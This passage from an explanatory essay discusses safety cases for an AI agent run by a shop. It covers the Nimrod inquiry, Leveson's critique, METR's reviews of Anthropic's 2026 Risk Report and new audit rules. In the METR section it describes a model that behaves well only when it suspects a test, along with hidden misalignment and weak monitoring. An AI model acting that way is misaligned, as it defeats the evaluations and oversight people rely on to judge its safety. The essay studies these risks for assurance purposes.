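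| A new data source | The tests against hidden instructions, and any failure rate based on the old mix of cases |
| A new use | Potentially everything, starting with the operating domain and the list of losses |

Dividing the case into claims saves work here. A new model doesn't affect the evidence that the backup is out of the agent's reach, so the shop needn't repeat those restorations. But someone has to check that the supplier's update changed only the model and didn't add a tool.

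The agent's surroundings can change too. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, UL 4600 covers such changes as well as updates and upgrades. An agent may also change itself. Pan and colleagues would treat every update that a self-improving system retains as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failure rates before and after. Otherwise, after a series of small updates, the shop's safety case, however thorough, might no longer apply to the agent it is running.

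### The Nimrod criticism

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The danger had been there for decades, and the safety case should have exposed it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that 30 years of successful flying had shown the Nimrod to be safe, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

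In 2011 Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, made the broader criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away the rest. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, and pointed out that there was little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson promotes a rival approach, but the shop could easily make the mistake she describes. After a year without a lost record, its staff may treat the next review as a formality, although a year without a loss is quite likely even if losses happen on average every six and a half years.

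Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the system write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases". Other defenders have tried to make doubt part of the method. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the people writing a safety case list the reasons a claim might be false and gain confidence in it only by ruling them out. The last column of the shop's table is a simple version of this method.

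These replies are only partly convincing, because authors can still choose doubts they know how to answer. But without a written argument, the bias would remain and be harder for an outsider to find. The best protection is probably a reviewer who did not build the system, gains nothing from its approval and has time to try to break it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the most prominent recent argument of this kind for AI models. The part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". Other claims concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned,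 with reversible and irreversible threats treated separately.

The "very unlikely" claim rests on four others, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models and tests of their alignment. Anthropic rates each of these more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they fail for different reasons, but a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could undermine several of them at once. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

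Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's outside judgement in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training.

They found the rest of the argument much weaker, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious objection, because a test that a dangerous model would also pass is poor evidence of safety. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

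The reasons for agreeing that a model is safe matter as much as the agreement itself. If the main reason is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, that reason weakens with each more capable model, whereas good safeguards might still work for the next one.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

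METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's argument, about AI that automates research, followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

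METR had much more access for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers can't fully check its reasoning about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and have to rely partly on its judgement.

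### New duties to have outside audits

Anthropic agreed to the terms of these reviews, but some outside scrutiny will soon be compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois passed the first state law requiring large developers of frontier AI to undergo annual independent audits. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

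The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, has an earlier deadline but is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they see the standards.

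Neither arrangement covers a shop that only uses an agent. The shop may eventually get to read an audit of its supplier, but that audit won't cover the shop's own tokens, database rules or backups. To check those, the shop can hire a tester who had no part in building them, give the tester a full copy of the system, and have the tester report directly to the owner. The tester should write the planted deletions and choose when to hold the restore drill, without warning the staff.
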